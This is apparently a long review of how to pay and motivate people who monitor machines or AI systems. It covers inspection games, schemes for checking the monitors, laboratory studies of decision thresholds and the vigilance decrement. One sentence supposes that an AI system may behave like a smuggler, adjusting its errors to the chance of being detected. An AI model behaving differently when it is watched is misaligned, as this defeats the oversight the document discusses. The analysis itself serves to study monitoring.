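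Basing pay on a longer run of periods also helps. Suppose faults occur in 0.1 percent of periods and the factory pays one bonus after 10,000 periods if the operator has missed no more than five faults. Her chance of earning it is 79 percent if she always looks and 7 percent if she never does. A bonus of about $14,000 is then enough, and it costs the factory about $1.10 a period on average. But 10,000 periods are ten months of full-time work, and the factory has to learn of every miss. An operator who knows she has already missed six faults has no reason to look again until the count restarts. If faults were ten times rarer, the same scheme would take more than eight years to pay out.

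Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists what Bastani and Cachon think a rational employer may do: limit or delay the use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The less reliable system can cost the employer less overall. Suppose a missed error costs $10,000, the worker catches 90 percent of errors when she checks, and the employer can pay only for correct results. If the AI errs once in 30 periods, getting her to check costs about $33 a period and the errors she misses cost another $33. If the AI errs once in 90 periods, her pay rises to $100 a period and the missed errors cost $11. The more reliable system therefore costs $111 a period instead of $67, and the employer would lose no more by dismissing her and letting the AI run alone.

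Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* likewise models people who put in less effort as an AI becomes more accurate, so improving the AI can make the combined performance of person and AI worse. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already analysed a similar trade-off for an organisation deciding whether a person or an AI should have the final say.

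A less drastic remedy is to make checking easier. Cachon argues in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. If the operator's effort cost 50 cents instead of $1, every reward in the table would halve. Cachon also stresses the skill of knowing when to leave a task to the AI and when to step in. Suppose all the faults on a line occur in the 10 percent of periods that follow a nozzle change. The operator can ignore the other periods, and the fault rate in those left to check is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, so the necessary reward falls from $1,670 to $167.

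These calculations assume that the worker knows how often the system fails. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies what happens when workers misjudge an AI's capability and choose their effort accordingly. An operator who believes that faults occur in 1 percent of periods will monitor only if each hit pays at least $167, even if the true rate is 5 percent and $33 should be enough. Telling her the true rate would be much cheaper than paying the higher reward.

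### When the fault responds to the monitor

A nozzle drifts whether or not anyone is watching it, but smugglers watch customs officers and adjust their behavior. Game theorists study cases like smuggling with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection.

Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1, and each violation she catches earns her 10. A violation is worth 2 to the violator, and the fine if she catches him is 10. If he always obeyed, she would never inspect, but then he would always violate, and she would want to inspect every time. No predictable choice is stable, so in equilibrium both act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing. The inspector is indifferent when 10 times the violation rate equals 1, so the violation rate is 10 percent. The violator is indifferent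 when 10 times the inspection rate equals 2, so the inspection rate is 20 percent.

The inspector's payoffs therefore determine how often people break the rule, while the violator's payoffs determine how often inspectors check. If the government doubles the fine, people violate less at first. Inspectors then find too few violations to cover their costs, so they inspect less, which makes violation attractive again. Violations eventually return to 10 percent, while inspections fall from 20 to 10 percent. As a result, undetected violations rise from 8 to 9 in every 100 opportunities.

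Now suppose the inspector's superiors get tired of wasted inspections and charge her 5 for each one that finds nothing. With v as the violation rate, inspecting is worthwhile only if

$$10v - 5(1-v) \ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v \ge 40\%.$$

The inspector holds back until violations have risen from 10 to 40 percent. The inspection rate then settles at the same 20 percent as before, because the violator's payoffs haven't changed, so an auditor who only counted inspections would miss the rise in violations. If violations had occurred at a fixed rate of 10 percent, like faults in a machine, the same charge would have ended inspections.

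Surprisingly, the game also predicts that bonuses for good behaviour can increase violations. If the inspector has to pay 5 to everyone she finds obeying the rule, each fruitless inspection costs her 5 more, and violations rise to 40 percent, as they did under the charge. If she instead keeps the fine of 10 from each violator on top of her reward, a catch is worth 20 and violations fall to 5 percent. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) tested fines and bonuses in a laboratory inspection game for which standard theory also predicts that fines for violators reduce violations and bonuses for the obedient increase them. The fines did reduce violations in the experiment.

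Rewards did better than that theory would suggest in a related experiment by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues. Employers could choose to reward or sanction an employee after seeing the results of a round. When they had to inspect first, rewards and sanctions reduced shirking equally well. When they could act without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers who had both tools relied mainly on rewards. Because the rewards were voluntary, employees may have been responding to goodwill as well as to the odds of an inspection. Employers can't assume that people will follow the equilibrium exactly.

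An inspection game is a good model when whoever causes the violation gains from it, can estimate the chance of an inspection, and can act on that estimate. Tax evaders and dishonest cashiers meet these conditions, but a nozzle does not. Some cases are mixed, such as when the factory's technicians clean the nozzles less often because they think nobody checks the scores. The fault rate then depends on the operator's habits, even though each fault looks random. An AI system resembles the smuggler if its behaviour depends on the chance of detection. If its errors are equally common whether or not anyone checks, it is more like the nozzle.

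### Who monitors the monitor?

The inspector in the game is rewarded for a real catch, but a monitor could invent one if only she knows what she saw. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to pay a monitor whose observations are private and take effort to make. The working paper, Rahman (2010), begins with an example in which Ann, a restaurant owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If Ann pays a bonus for each mismatch, Bob will report one without counting, and if she pays a bonus for each night without a mismatch, he will report that everything is fine. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count the money.

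In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till herself on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

In the formal version, a monitor reports whether a worker is working or shirking, and looking takes effort that costs her $1. The employer occasionally tells the worker in secret to shirk. If this happens 5 percent of the time, the employer pays the monitor $1.05 for correctly reporting work and $20 for correctly reporting shirking. Without looking, she earns about $1 on average, whether she always reports work (95 percent of $1.05) or always reports shirking (5 percent of $20). Looking earns her about $2 on average, which leaves about $1 after the cost of effort, so she is just willing to look. Slightly larger payments would make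 her prefer it.

Rahman's monitor sees the truth whenever she looks, but the operator on the filling line, with her threshold at 60, is right only 84 percent of the time. Looking would therefore earn her $1.68 instead of the $2 she would earn with perfect accuracy, which is too little to justify the effort. The company would have to raise the payments by almost half, to about $1.54 and $29, to make looking worthwhile.

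The tests are necessary in this model because if the worker never shirked, the monitor could report work every time without looking, and then the worker would have no reason to work. The employer can test less often by paying more for each correct report of shirking, but a test rate of one in 1,000 requires a payment of $1,000. Rahman accepts that real payments are limited, and treats almost perfect behaviour as a benchmark that employers approach as they can pay more.

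Rahman argues that the employer does not need a second person to check the monitor for subtler shortcuts, and a third to check the second. If a shortcut changes the pattern of the monitor's reports, the employer can discourage it by tying the monitor's pay to the secret instructions. A shortcut that never changes the pattern, whatever the workers do, detects shirking as well as full monitoring does, so the employer doesn't need to prevent it.

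In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had instead proposed letting the monitor keep the firm's profits. Rahman objects that such a monitor pays the workers with her own money, so she has a reason not to confirm that they worked.

Collusion is a more serious weakness in Rahman's own scheme. If a worker tells the monitor about his secret instructions, she no longer needs to look. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) considers self-interested guardians who watch one another in a chain, where any two neighbours can bargain to avoid a punishment. In that setting, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit.

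Random faults create another difficulty, because they can lead to a penalty for an accurate report. If a waiter miscounts the change on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the mismatch. This doesn't happen in Rahman's example of the worker and the monitor, because the worker shirks only when told to. On the filling line, nozzles drift even when nobody has planted a fault, so the company would have to pay for reports of genuine faults as well as planted ones.

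Yin and colleagues' remedy for the contracting paradox keeps the planted faults but drops the penalty for reporting real ones. The employer deliberately makes the AI err in a small share of tasks and pays the worker a bonus for each of these errors she corrects. The reward for effort then depends on how often the employer plants an error rather than how often the AI makes one itself. If the drug company planted faults in 2 percent of periods, a bonus of $83 for each one caught would make the operator's effort worthwhile even if real faults almost never occurred, as long as she couldn't tell the two apart. The company would still need a penalty for false alarms, because the bonus would also give her a reason to press the button every ten minutes.

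## Laboratory tests of how far people move their threshold

Unlike the operator in the calculations so far, who responds perfectly to her pay, people in laboratory experiments usually move their threshold toward the one that would earn them the most but stop well short of it.

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people two squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 white dots and the other with 85, and asked which held more. Just before or just after the dots, a cue showed how many points each answer would earn if correct. On some trials both answers were worth 1 point, and on others one was worth 3 and the other 1. Wrong answers earned nothing. The points counted towards a cash bonus, but participants weren't told after a trial whether they had been right.

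For a monitor, this is like earning 3 points for a hit, 1 for a correct rejection and nothing for either error. The two sides were equally likely to hold more dots, so β* is 1/3. To earn the most points, a participant should have chosen the side with the larger reward whenever it had more than a 25 percent chance of being correct.

Zheng and colleagues measured each threshold's distance, in standard deviations, from the neutral point midway between the two bell curves. They also ran a version in which both answers were worth 1 point but the cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct, which gives the same β*. Each cell in the table shows two medians, one for cues that favoured the left and one for cues that favoured the right.

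| Cue | Time of the cue | Actual distance from neutral | Best distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side pays 3 points, the other 1 | Before the dots | 0.19 and 0.23 | 0.69 and 0.67 |
| One side pays 3 points, the other 1 | After the dots | 0.30 and 0.23 | 0.73 and 0.74 |
| One side is three times as likely | Before the dots | 0.58 and 0.55 | 0.76 and 0.79 |
| One side is three times as likely | After the dots | 0.75 and 0.67 | 0.95 and 0.91 |

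Judging by the ratio of the medians, people moved their threshold about a third of the way to the best one when the payoffs differed, and about three quarters of the way when the stated base rates differed. They under-adjusted in both cases, but much more for payoffs.

People were able to hold a stricter standard than this. In another part of the experiment, they chose a side and then reported whether they were more than 75 percent sure. In theory, being that sure takes the same amount of evidence as choosing a one-point answer over a three-point one. The thresholds for "sure it is left" and "sure it is right" averaged about 1.7 standard deviations apart, whereas the two thresholds under unequal payoffs were only 0.7 to 0.9 apart.

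### Payoffs against base rates

The table's best values assume the cue's stated odds of 3 to 1, but the side it favoured was correct on only 66 percent of trials, which is closer to 2 to 1. Someone who knew the true rate should have moved their threshold about 60 percent as far as those values, and the participants moved further than that. They had little chance of discovering the true rate without feedback, so it is reasonable to judge them against the stated odds.

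Smaller experiments with much more practice give less consistent results. Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, asked ten people, including three of the researchers, whether a faint striped patch leaned left or right. Each person did seven sessions of 700 trials, with feedback after every answer and a leaderboard. In some sessions one answer was worth twice as much as the other, in some one was three times as likely to be correct, and in some both differed. Eight of the ten moved their threshold too little in response to both payoffs and base rates. The shortfall was significantly larger for payoffs in five of those eight and for base rates in one, but the average difference across the group was not significant. One participant consistently moved the threshold the wrong way.

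Locke and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found that most studies report that people under-adjust more to payoffs than to base rates. One of the few exceptions is an undated conference poster by Ackermann, Pomplun and Landy, *Conservatism in a 2AFC Task*, in which six observers came closer to the best threshold when payoffs differed than when base rates did. The imbalances were milder than in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, with the best β always within a factor of about 1.8 of 1. Observers also lost 100 points for each error, which may have made the payoffs harder to overlook. Six people are too few to overturn the usual finding, but their results give some reason to doubt that it always holds.

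The difference matters when faults are rare and costly, because rarity raises the best threshold and cost lowers it. On the drug line, the 5 percent base rate alone would raise the best threshold from 60 to 74.7. The employer gains nine times as much from catching a fault as it loses from a needless stop, which brings the best threshold back down to 63.7. If the operator's pay has the same nine-to-one ratio, but she makes three quarters of the adjustment for the base rate and a third of the adjustment for the payoffs, as people did in the dots task, she would stop the line at about 67.4 and catch 60 percent of faults instead of 73 percent. If she made half of each adjustment, she would stop it at 61.9, which is slightly too lenient. Under-adjustment can therefore make a monitor of rare faults too strict or too lenient, depending on which adjustment falls further short.

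This calculation adds the two adjustments together, as the theory does. Locke and colleagues tested that assumption in sessions where the rarer answer paid double, and it failed for four of their ten participants, whose thresholds differed clearly from the sum of their separate adjustments. Most of the ten set their thresholds between the neutral point and the best threshold, while three went past the best threshold in the direction of the more common answer. An employer therefore can't predict with much confidence what a particular monitor will do when payoffs favor one answer and base rates favor the other, even after measuring her response to each.

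### The order and size of the payoffs

Garcia, Rafaï and Massoni (2017), in *Information Order Shifts Criterion Placement in Perceptual Decisions*, suspected that part of the problem lay in how experimenters present payoffs. Most experiments fix the payoffs for a long series of trials and show the evidence immediately before each decision, so the evidence is freshest in mind when people decide. The researchers had 58 students judge which of two circles held more dots, and changed the payoff table on every trial. The students saw the table before the dots in half of the blocks and after them in the other half.

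The best β was again 1/3, while a student who cared only about being right would have used 1. The students' average β was 0.95 when they saw the payoffs first and 0.86 when they saw them last. On a logarithmic scale, those averages are about 5 and 14 percent of the way from 1 to 1/3. Showing the payoffs last helped, but the students still behaved almost as if the two answers paid the same.

Zheng and colleagues also found that people moved their threshold slightly more when the reward cue followed the dots, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Garcia and colleagues think that people partly forget what they see first while they work on what comes second. Consistent with this, their students were slightly better at telling the circles apart when the dots came last, though the evidence for that is weak. If the explanation is right, a reminder of the rewards and penalties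 beside the stop button would shift an operator's threshold more than the same information in a morning briefing, with a small risk of distracting the operator from the evidence.

Garcia and colleagues also varied how much was at stake while keeping the best threshold the same.

| Payoff table | Correct, better-paid side | Correct, other side | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 12 | 10 | 9 |
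| Intermediate | 17 | 5 | −1 |
| High contrast | 21 | 1 | −9 |

In every row, a correct answer gains three times as many points over an error on the better-rewarded side as on the other, from 3 versus 1 in the first row to 30 versus 10 in the last. Students came significantly closer to the best threshold with the high-contrast table than with the low-contrast one, while results with the intermediate table did not differ reliably from either.

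The improvement was small for a tenfold increase in stakes. The experimenters paid for 28 randomly chosen decisions, at 10 points to the Australian dollar. A student with a d′ of 1, about the average in this experiment, would lose about 48 cents over 28 decisions with the low-contrast table by staying at the neutral point instead of the best threshold, and about $4.80 with the high-contrast table. The larger loss was big enough to matter, since the average student took home $22.80.

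Garcia and colleagues' students moved their thresholds much less than Zheng and colleagues' participants did. Two features of the designs may explain this. Zheng and colleagues printed "1 point" or "3 points" above each square, whereas Garcia and colleagues' students had to compare the entries of a table, including what they would get for errors. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, which may have made accuracy seem like the goal.

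### When the evidence is nearly worthless

People lose the most by ignoring the payoffs when the evidence is poor. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, made the evidence poor by using computer-drawn people who had different faces but shared a small set of bodies, hairstyles and clothes. Students studied 70 of these figures for two seconds each, then judged whether each figure in a longer series was old or new. Their average d′ was about 0.15, barely better than guessing.

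In the payoff condition, half of the figures were old, and every correct answer earned 10 cents. In some blocks, a miss (calling an old figure new) cost 20 cents and a false alarm (calling a new figure old) cost nothing. In other blocks, the penalties were reversed. The best β was therefore 1/3 or 3, as in the dots experiments, but because d′ was 0.15, the best threshold was more than seven standard deviations from neutral. In effect, the students should have always answered "old" when misses were penalized and "new" when false alarms were.

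Without feedback, participants made the expensive error on about 30 percent of the trials where it was possible. They still made it on about 20 percent when they got feedback after every answer, including a message when they lost 20 cents.

It is easy to work out what this cost them. If the evidence is worthless and a student gives the safe answer on a share s of trials, the average earnings per trial in cents are

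$$\tfrac12\,[10s - 20(1-s)] + \tfrac12\,[10(1-s)] = 10s - 5.$$

A student who always gave the safe answer would have earned 5 cents a trial. Students without feedback gave it about 70 percent of the time and so earned about 2 cents a trial, while those with feedback earned about 3.

Kantner and colleagues first ran the task as a simulated security patrol, then added the payments because errors on the patrol had no real consequences for the students. In one part of the patrol story, missing a suspect would leave a dangerous person free, and in another, a false alarm would get an innocent person hunted down and probably injured. Without feedback, the story, the payments and an announced change in base rates all shifted people's thresholds by about the same amount.

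In a further experiment, the students had to carry out a patrol without having studied any suspects, supposedly because their equipment had broken down. They were told that clothing, skin colour and expression revealed nothing. They moved their thresholds further than on a normal patrol, at least if they had done a normal patrol first, but they still committed the forbidden error in about a quarter or more of the relevant cases. Some said afterwards that they had used the figures' appearance anyway, because they had "nothing else to go on".

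### Why people stop short

One reason people adjust their threshold too little is that this reduces their earnings only slightly in ordinary tasks, because the payoff curve is flat near its maximum. In the experiment of Zheng and colleagues, the best distances from neutral under unequal payoffs correspond to a d′ of about 1.6. At that sensitivity, 100 trials with unequal rewards earn an average of 158 points with a neutral threshold, 163 with a threshold 0.25 from neutral, and 167 with the best one. Moving about a third of the way therefore achieves more than half of the possible improvement. Someone adjusting by trial and error would have little reason to go further. Consistent with this explanation, people come closer to the best threshold at a d′ of about 2, where the curve is steeper, than at a d′ of 1.

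The flatness of the earnings curve can't explain why people respond more to base rates than to payoffs. When one side is three times as likely and both answers pay 1 point, expected earnings at every threshold are exactly half of what they are when the sides are equally likely and pay 3 points and 1 point. The curve for unequal payoffs therefore has the same shape but is twice as steep in points, so if flatness were the only cause, people would adjust to payoffs at least as well as to base rates. Flatness also can't explain the students who lost money on worthless evidence, because every additional safe answer in their task raised earnings by the same amount.

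Maddox and Bohil proposed that people want to be right as well as rich. In their model, as Locke and colleagues describe it, the threshold is a weighted average of the one that earns the most and the one that gives the most correct answers:

$$k = w\,k_{\text{reward}} + (1-w)\,k_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

When only the payoffs differ, the neutral threshold is the most accurate, so a person with a w of 1/3 moves a third of the way from it to the threshold with the best payoff. When only the base rates differ, the same threshold maximizes both accuracy and payoff, so the person has no reason to stop short of it. The model therefore predicts that people move closer to the best threshold when base rates differ than when payoffs differ, which the flat maximum does not explain. In the dots task, moving from neutral to the best threshold for unequal payoffs would have lowered accuracy from 79 to 74 percent,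 whereas moving a third of the way lowered it by less than one percentage point.

But the model also predicts that people will adjust fully to base rates, and they made only three quarters of that adjustment. Some other cause must explain the shortfall. If that cause also reduces the response to payoffs by a quarter, a w of about 0.45 would reproduce both results.

The model fits the results less well when the evidence is nearly worthless. Kantner and colleagues' students could be right about 53 percent of the time if they used their memories and 50 percent if they always gave the safe answer, so choosing the safe answer for the money would have barely lowered their accuracy. When base rates were unequal, always giving the more common answer would have raised their accuracy to 70 percent. A person who cared about accuracy should have moved their threshold much further for the base rates than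 for the money, yet the students moved theirs equally far for both. The model could still hold if the students badly overrated their memories.

### Distorted values and odds

People may choose the best threshold for how the payoffs feel to them rather than for the values on the screen. Three points may not feel three times as good as one. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested this by measuring the distortions in a separate task. Their subjects first made 400 choices between lotteries, from which the researchers estimated how each person valued money and probability. The same people then looked for a faint target in one of two places, with different rewards and probabilities for each place.

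In their model, an amount V has the value V^α, where an α below 1 means that value grows less than proportionally with the amount. If 3 points in the dots task feel like 3^α, the logarithm of the best β falls from ln 3 to α ln 3, so a person should move only a fraction α of the way to ln 3. Ackermann and Landy took 0.65 as a typical α from earlier research. With that α, a person should move 65 percent of the way, about twice as far as people did.

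Their formula for probabilities similarly turns odds of 3 to 1 into odds of 3^γ to 1, with a typical γ of 0.5. If people distort an announced base rate as they distort lottery odds, they should move their threshold only half of the way when the base rate changes and 65 percent of the way when the payoffs change, which is the reverse of the usual finding.

Ackermann and Landy's direct test also went against the simple form of the idea, because the thresholds were not close to the best ones even after allowing for each subject's distortions. A better predictor was how steeply the subjective payoff rises as the threshold moves away from neutral. The same slope calculated from undistorted payoffs also predicted the thresholds, but less well. Ackermann and Landy concluded that people start from neutral, estimate how much they stand to gain by moving, and move further when the gain looks larger.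 On this view, distorted values matter because they change how worthwhile the first step seems. This account alone doesn't explain why people move further for base rates than for payoffs, since in the dots task the first step earned more points when the payoffs differed.

### Learning from results

Other explanations focus on learning from experience. In a 1998 paper, the psychologist Ido Erev modelled people as trying out thresholds and returning to those that had paid well. Such a learner would improve slowly and could easily settle on the wrong threshold, because near the best one, differences in average pay are small compared with the effects of chance.

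People move their threshold further when they get feedback. In the payoff condition of Kantner and colleagues' experiment, the thresholds in the two kinds of block were about 1 standard deviation apart without feedback and between 1.6 and 1.9 apart with it. The effect also depends on the content of the feedback. Garcia and colleagues list several experiments in which people came closer to the best threshold after seeing what an ideal decision maker, or the best performer from an earlier session, would have answered. In an experiment by Han and Dobbins, the computer falsely marked one type of error as correct, and the participants' thresholds moved without their knowing it, according to *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?* (Layher, Dixit and Miller, 2020).

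Ordinary feedback can push people's threshold the wrong way. In the first version of Kantner and colleagues' patrol, only 30 percent of the figures were suspects. For one part, students were told that letting a suspect go was the error to avoid and that stopping innocent people hardly mattered. In that part, the miss rate was about 10 percentage points higher among students who got feedback than among those who got none, although each miss brought a rebuke in red letters. The researchers think the feedback taught students how rare suspects were, and that they began to favour "innocent" to be right more often. When half of the figures were suspects, feedback reduced misses as intended. People who monitor reliable machines learn much the same thing every day, since most of their stops turn out to be unnecessary.

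Poor learning can't be the only reason people adjust their threshold too little. Zheng and colleagues' participants had no feedback to learn from, yet they moved a third of the way to the optimal threshold as soon as they saw the payoffs. In the patrol task with no suspects to remember, the students had a rule that needed no learning, and many broke it.

Kantner and colleagues favour an idea that Green and Swets raised in 1966, that people are reluctant to ignore the evidence in front of them. An extreme threshold means giving the same answer whatever one sees, and people may feel that this is the wrong way to do a perception or memory experiment. Boredom with repeating one answer is a less likely cause, because few people would give up half of their bonus for variety. Reluctance to ignore evidence explains the results with near-worthless evidence better than the other accounts do. It does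 not explain the gap between payoffs and base rates in the dots task, where both cues required people to override the same evidence to the same degree.

These causes probably combine. A wish to be accurate best explains why money moves people less than base rates do, and reluctance to ignore evidence best explains why they use even bad evidence. The flat maximum helps to explain why experience corrects neither habit, since in most tasks these habits reduce people's payoffs only slightly. This suggests that remedies should differ between workplaces. Larger payments address only the flat maximum, whereas a monitor who thinks her job is to be right needs to hear that her employer prefers some needless stops.

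### Stable differences between people

People move their threshold a third of the way on average, but the distance varies greatly. Kantner and colleagues' second experiment produced 468 measurements of how far a person's thresholds moved between blocks. The movement was close to the maximum possible in 22 of them, close to zero in 46, and at neither extreme in the other 400.

Layher and colleagues tested whether such differences last. In two of their experiments, people took memory tests on ten separate days over six weeks, and in another they took both memory and visual tests in two sessions. The researchers used instructions, payoffs or base rates to give people reasons to change their thresholds, and always explained those reasons. People who moved their thresholds far on one occasion tended to do so on others, on both kinds of test and whatever the reason for moving. Layher and colleagues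 describe this tendency as a stable trait.

How far people move their threshold also appears to be distinct from skill. In an earlier experiment by Aminoff and colleagues, which Layher and colleagues cite, threshold shifts in a memory test for words had a correlation of 0.58 with those in a memory test for faces. The correlations for how well people told old items from new in the two tests were only 0.07 and 0.22. But another study that Layher and colleagues cite found a correlation of just 0.17 between threshold shifts in a memory test for faces and those in a search for white blobs on a noisy background.

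Layher and colleagues could not explain how far people moved their thresholds by personality, motivation, performance on other cognitive tasks, or how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. Many people who hardly moved their thresholds still required very strong evidence before reporting high confidence. The researchers concluded that these people could have moved their thresholds further but were unwilling to.

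An employer who wants monitors to respond to costs would therefore learn more from a short test of how they respond to changed payoffs than from a personality questionnaire or an eyesight test. The test would also show which monitors ignore such changes, and the employer could give them an explicit rule, such as "stop at any score above 64". None of these experiments tested such a rule on working monitors, and the patrol results suggest that some people would override it.

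### Do payoffs also sharpen perception?

Payoffs could in principle change sensitivity as well as the threshold, if people look harder when more is at stake. Sengupta and Sridharan (2025), in *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making*, separated the two effects. They showed 24 people a striped patch on each side of a screen, blanked the screen briefly, and showed the patches again. Either patch might have rotated in the meantime. An arrow then pointed to one side, and the participant reported whether the patch there had changed.

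In one session, correct answers about one side earned more than correct answers about the other, and hits and correct rejections on the same side earned the same amount. People became better at detecting changes on the side that paid more. When the higher reward switched sides, sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.43 on the side that had become more valuable and fell by 0.60 on the other, but the thresholds did not change.

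In the other session, both sides paid the same on average, but on one side hits earned more than correct rejections for a short run of trials, and then correct rejections earned more. People moved their threshold on that side in the profitable direction, and switching the payoffs had no significant effect on sensitivity. Brain recordings showed the usual signs of attention to one side of the screen only when the two sides differed in average pay.

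The result suggests that if an operator watches two lines, raising the pay for all correct decisions about one would draw her attention to it, partly at the expense of the other. Raising the pay for hits alone would make her more willing to stop that line but no better at seeing its faults. The experiment did not compare high pay with low pay on both sides at once, so it does not show whether more money can increase total attention.

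Changing the payoffs can also lower measured sensitivity. In the second session, sensitivity was somewhat lower on the side where the payoffs for hits and correct rejections kept switching than on the side where they stayed constant. Zheng and colleagues also found that d′ fell slightly, by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, when people moved their thresholds in response to payoffs. They attribute this to thresholds that vary from trial to trial, and vary more the further they are from neutral. A change in pay can therefore make a monitor look less perceptive than she is, as Winterfeldt and Edwards's calculation implied.

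Payoffs can affect reported confidence too. A radiologist who calls a doubtful shadow a tumour because a miss would be terrible should not feel any surer that it is one. Locke and colleagues asked their participants to rate their confidence after every answer, and none of the ten did so as the ideal theory requires. In the model that best described the group, confidence ratings shifted with the payoffs, so people felt surer of answers because they paid more. Some participants made the opposite mistake, ignoring base rates as well as payoffs. An employer therefore cannot assume that a monitor's stated confidence is unaffected by her incentives.

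### From dots to shutdowns

Deciding whether to shut down a plant differs from these tasks in ways that could change how much people under-adjust, or even lead them to over-adjust. The payoff ratios in the experiments were 2 or 3 to 1, while a missed fault in a chemical plant may do a thousand times as much harm as a needless stop. If people always moved a third of the way on the logarithmic scale, they would treat a ratio of 1,000 to 1 as if it were 10 to 1, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. That shortfall would be far more serious than any in the dots task. But a possible disaster may hold people's attention in a way that 3 points do not, and experiments with points can't show which of these happens.

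Repetition also makes each error matter less in the laboratory. A participant who makes hundreds of decisions for a few cents each can treat an error as part of the average, and nobody asks her to explain it. An operator may make one shutdown decision in a year and remember it for the rest of her career. Her fear of blame for that decision should count among her payoffs, but the experimenters' payoff tables included only points, money or an imaginary patrol.

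In most of the tasks, the two answers also took equal effort, such as pressing one key for "left" or another for "right", and neither was the default if the participant did nothing. Stopping a plant means interrupting colleagues and overriding a default, so a person might need more evidence to do it than to give an answer with the same payoffs on a screen.

Rare faults also make experiments difficult. To locate a person's threshold, researchers need both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate, so they need many faults. If only one trial in 1,000 contained a fault, three quarters of 288-trial sessions, the length Garcia and colleagues used, would contain none.

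## Payoffs in long watches and searches for rare targets

In most of the laboratory tasks described so far, a target appeared on about half of the trials and people answered every few seconds. People monitoring real machines wait much longer between faults, and the waiting affects how well they watch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people who watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double steps caught fewer of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it.

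An employer who wants to use money to counter the decline in detections over a long watch needs to know its cause. The monitor may have become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones, she may see as well as before but want more evidence before reporting a fault, or she may have stopped looking for minutes at a time. A larger reward for hits gives her a direct reason to accept weaker evidence, but it can help with the other two problems only by getting her to try harder.

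### Why detections fall

Three papers in 1963 proposed different causes for the decline in detections during a watch. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers keep their sensitivity but adopt a stricter threshold. Jane Mackworth and Taylor measured a fall in d′, an index of sensitivity, in observers who watched a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses. Jerison and Pickett proposed that the cause lies in observers' decisions about whether to look at the display. Someone who daydreams for five minutes makes no correct detections or false alarms in that time, without having become more cautious or less perceptive.

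Parasuraman partly reconciled the first two results in 1979. He argued that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as when listening for a slightly louder tone in a series of identical ones. On that task, his listeners' sensitivity (d′) fell over the watch at 30 tones a minute but not at 15. Hits and false alarms declined at both speeds, which suggests that listeners became stricter about what they reported as a signal. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled data from 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority, including many with slow events.

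That seemed to settle the matter in favour of sensitivity, until Thomson and colleagues objected that the measurements were unreliable because the observers made so few false alarms.

### Why rare false alarms hide the cause

Suppose the drug line's better sensors, with a d′ of 3, produce a reading every 18 seconds, or 200 an hour. An operator begins her watch with a threshold of 75 and catches 69 percent of faults, but by the end she catches 50 percent. Any of the three changes below could explain the drop.

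| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 200 sound readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 69% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| Her threshold rises to 80 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Her d′ falls to 2.5 | 50% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| She ignores 28 percent of readings | 50% | 0.4% | 0.9 |

The three explanations predict the same hit rate, and their predicted false alarm rates differ by less than one an hour, so researchers could not choose between them using data from one person's watch.

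The usual formula for d′ can show a loss of sensitivity when the operator has only raised her threshold. If she makes no false alarms at the start or the end, the standard correction gives her the same small false-alarm rate both times. Only her hit rate changes, so her calculated d′ falls by 0.5. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a false-alarm rate that starts near zero has no room to fall.

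Thomson and colleagues showed this by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. One group also saw names of animals without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets and were confusing enough to produce false alarms. When the researchers compared the targets with only these names, people's thresholds had become stricter and their sensitivity had not changed. When they pooled all the non-targets, as most earlier researchers would have done, the same people appeared to have lost sensitivity.

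Fraulini and colleagues disputed this argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's team ignored much of the earlier evidence. Klein and Feltmate also describe a later experiment that varied the strength of the signal and found lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses together. But when other researchers applied the same method to a large data set that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, they found evidence of lapses instead.

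Lapses are easier to spot when people have to answer every time, because silence then no longer counts as a "no". *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, a conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), reports a task in which people judged every image in a continuous stream as short (1.64 seconds) or long (2.04 seconds). One image in ten was long. As the task went on, people gave fewer "long" answers, both correct and incorrect. Their threshold for answering "long" became stricter, while d′ did not change significantly. They also skipped more images, but this did not account for the change in threshold. Someone who must answer every two seconds has less chance to drift off than someone who acts only when there is a fault, so lapses may matter more in an ordinary watch.

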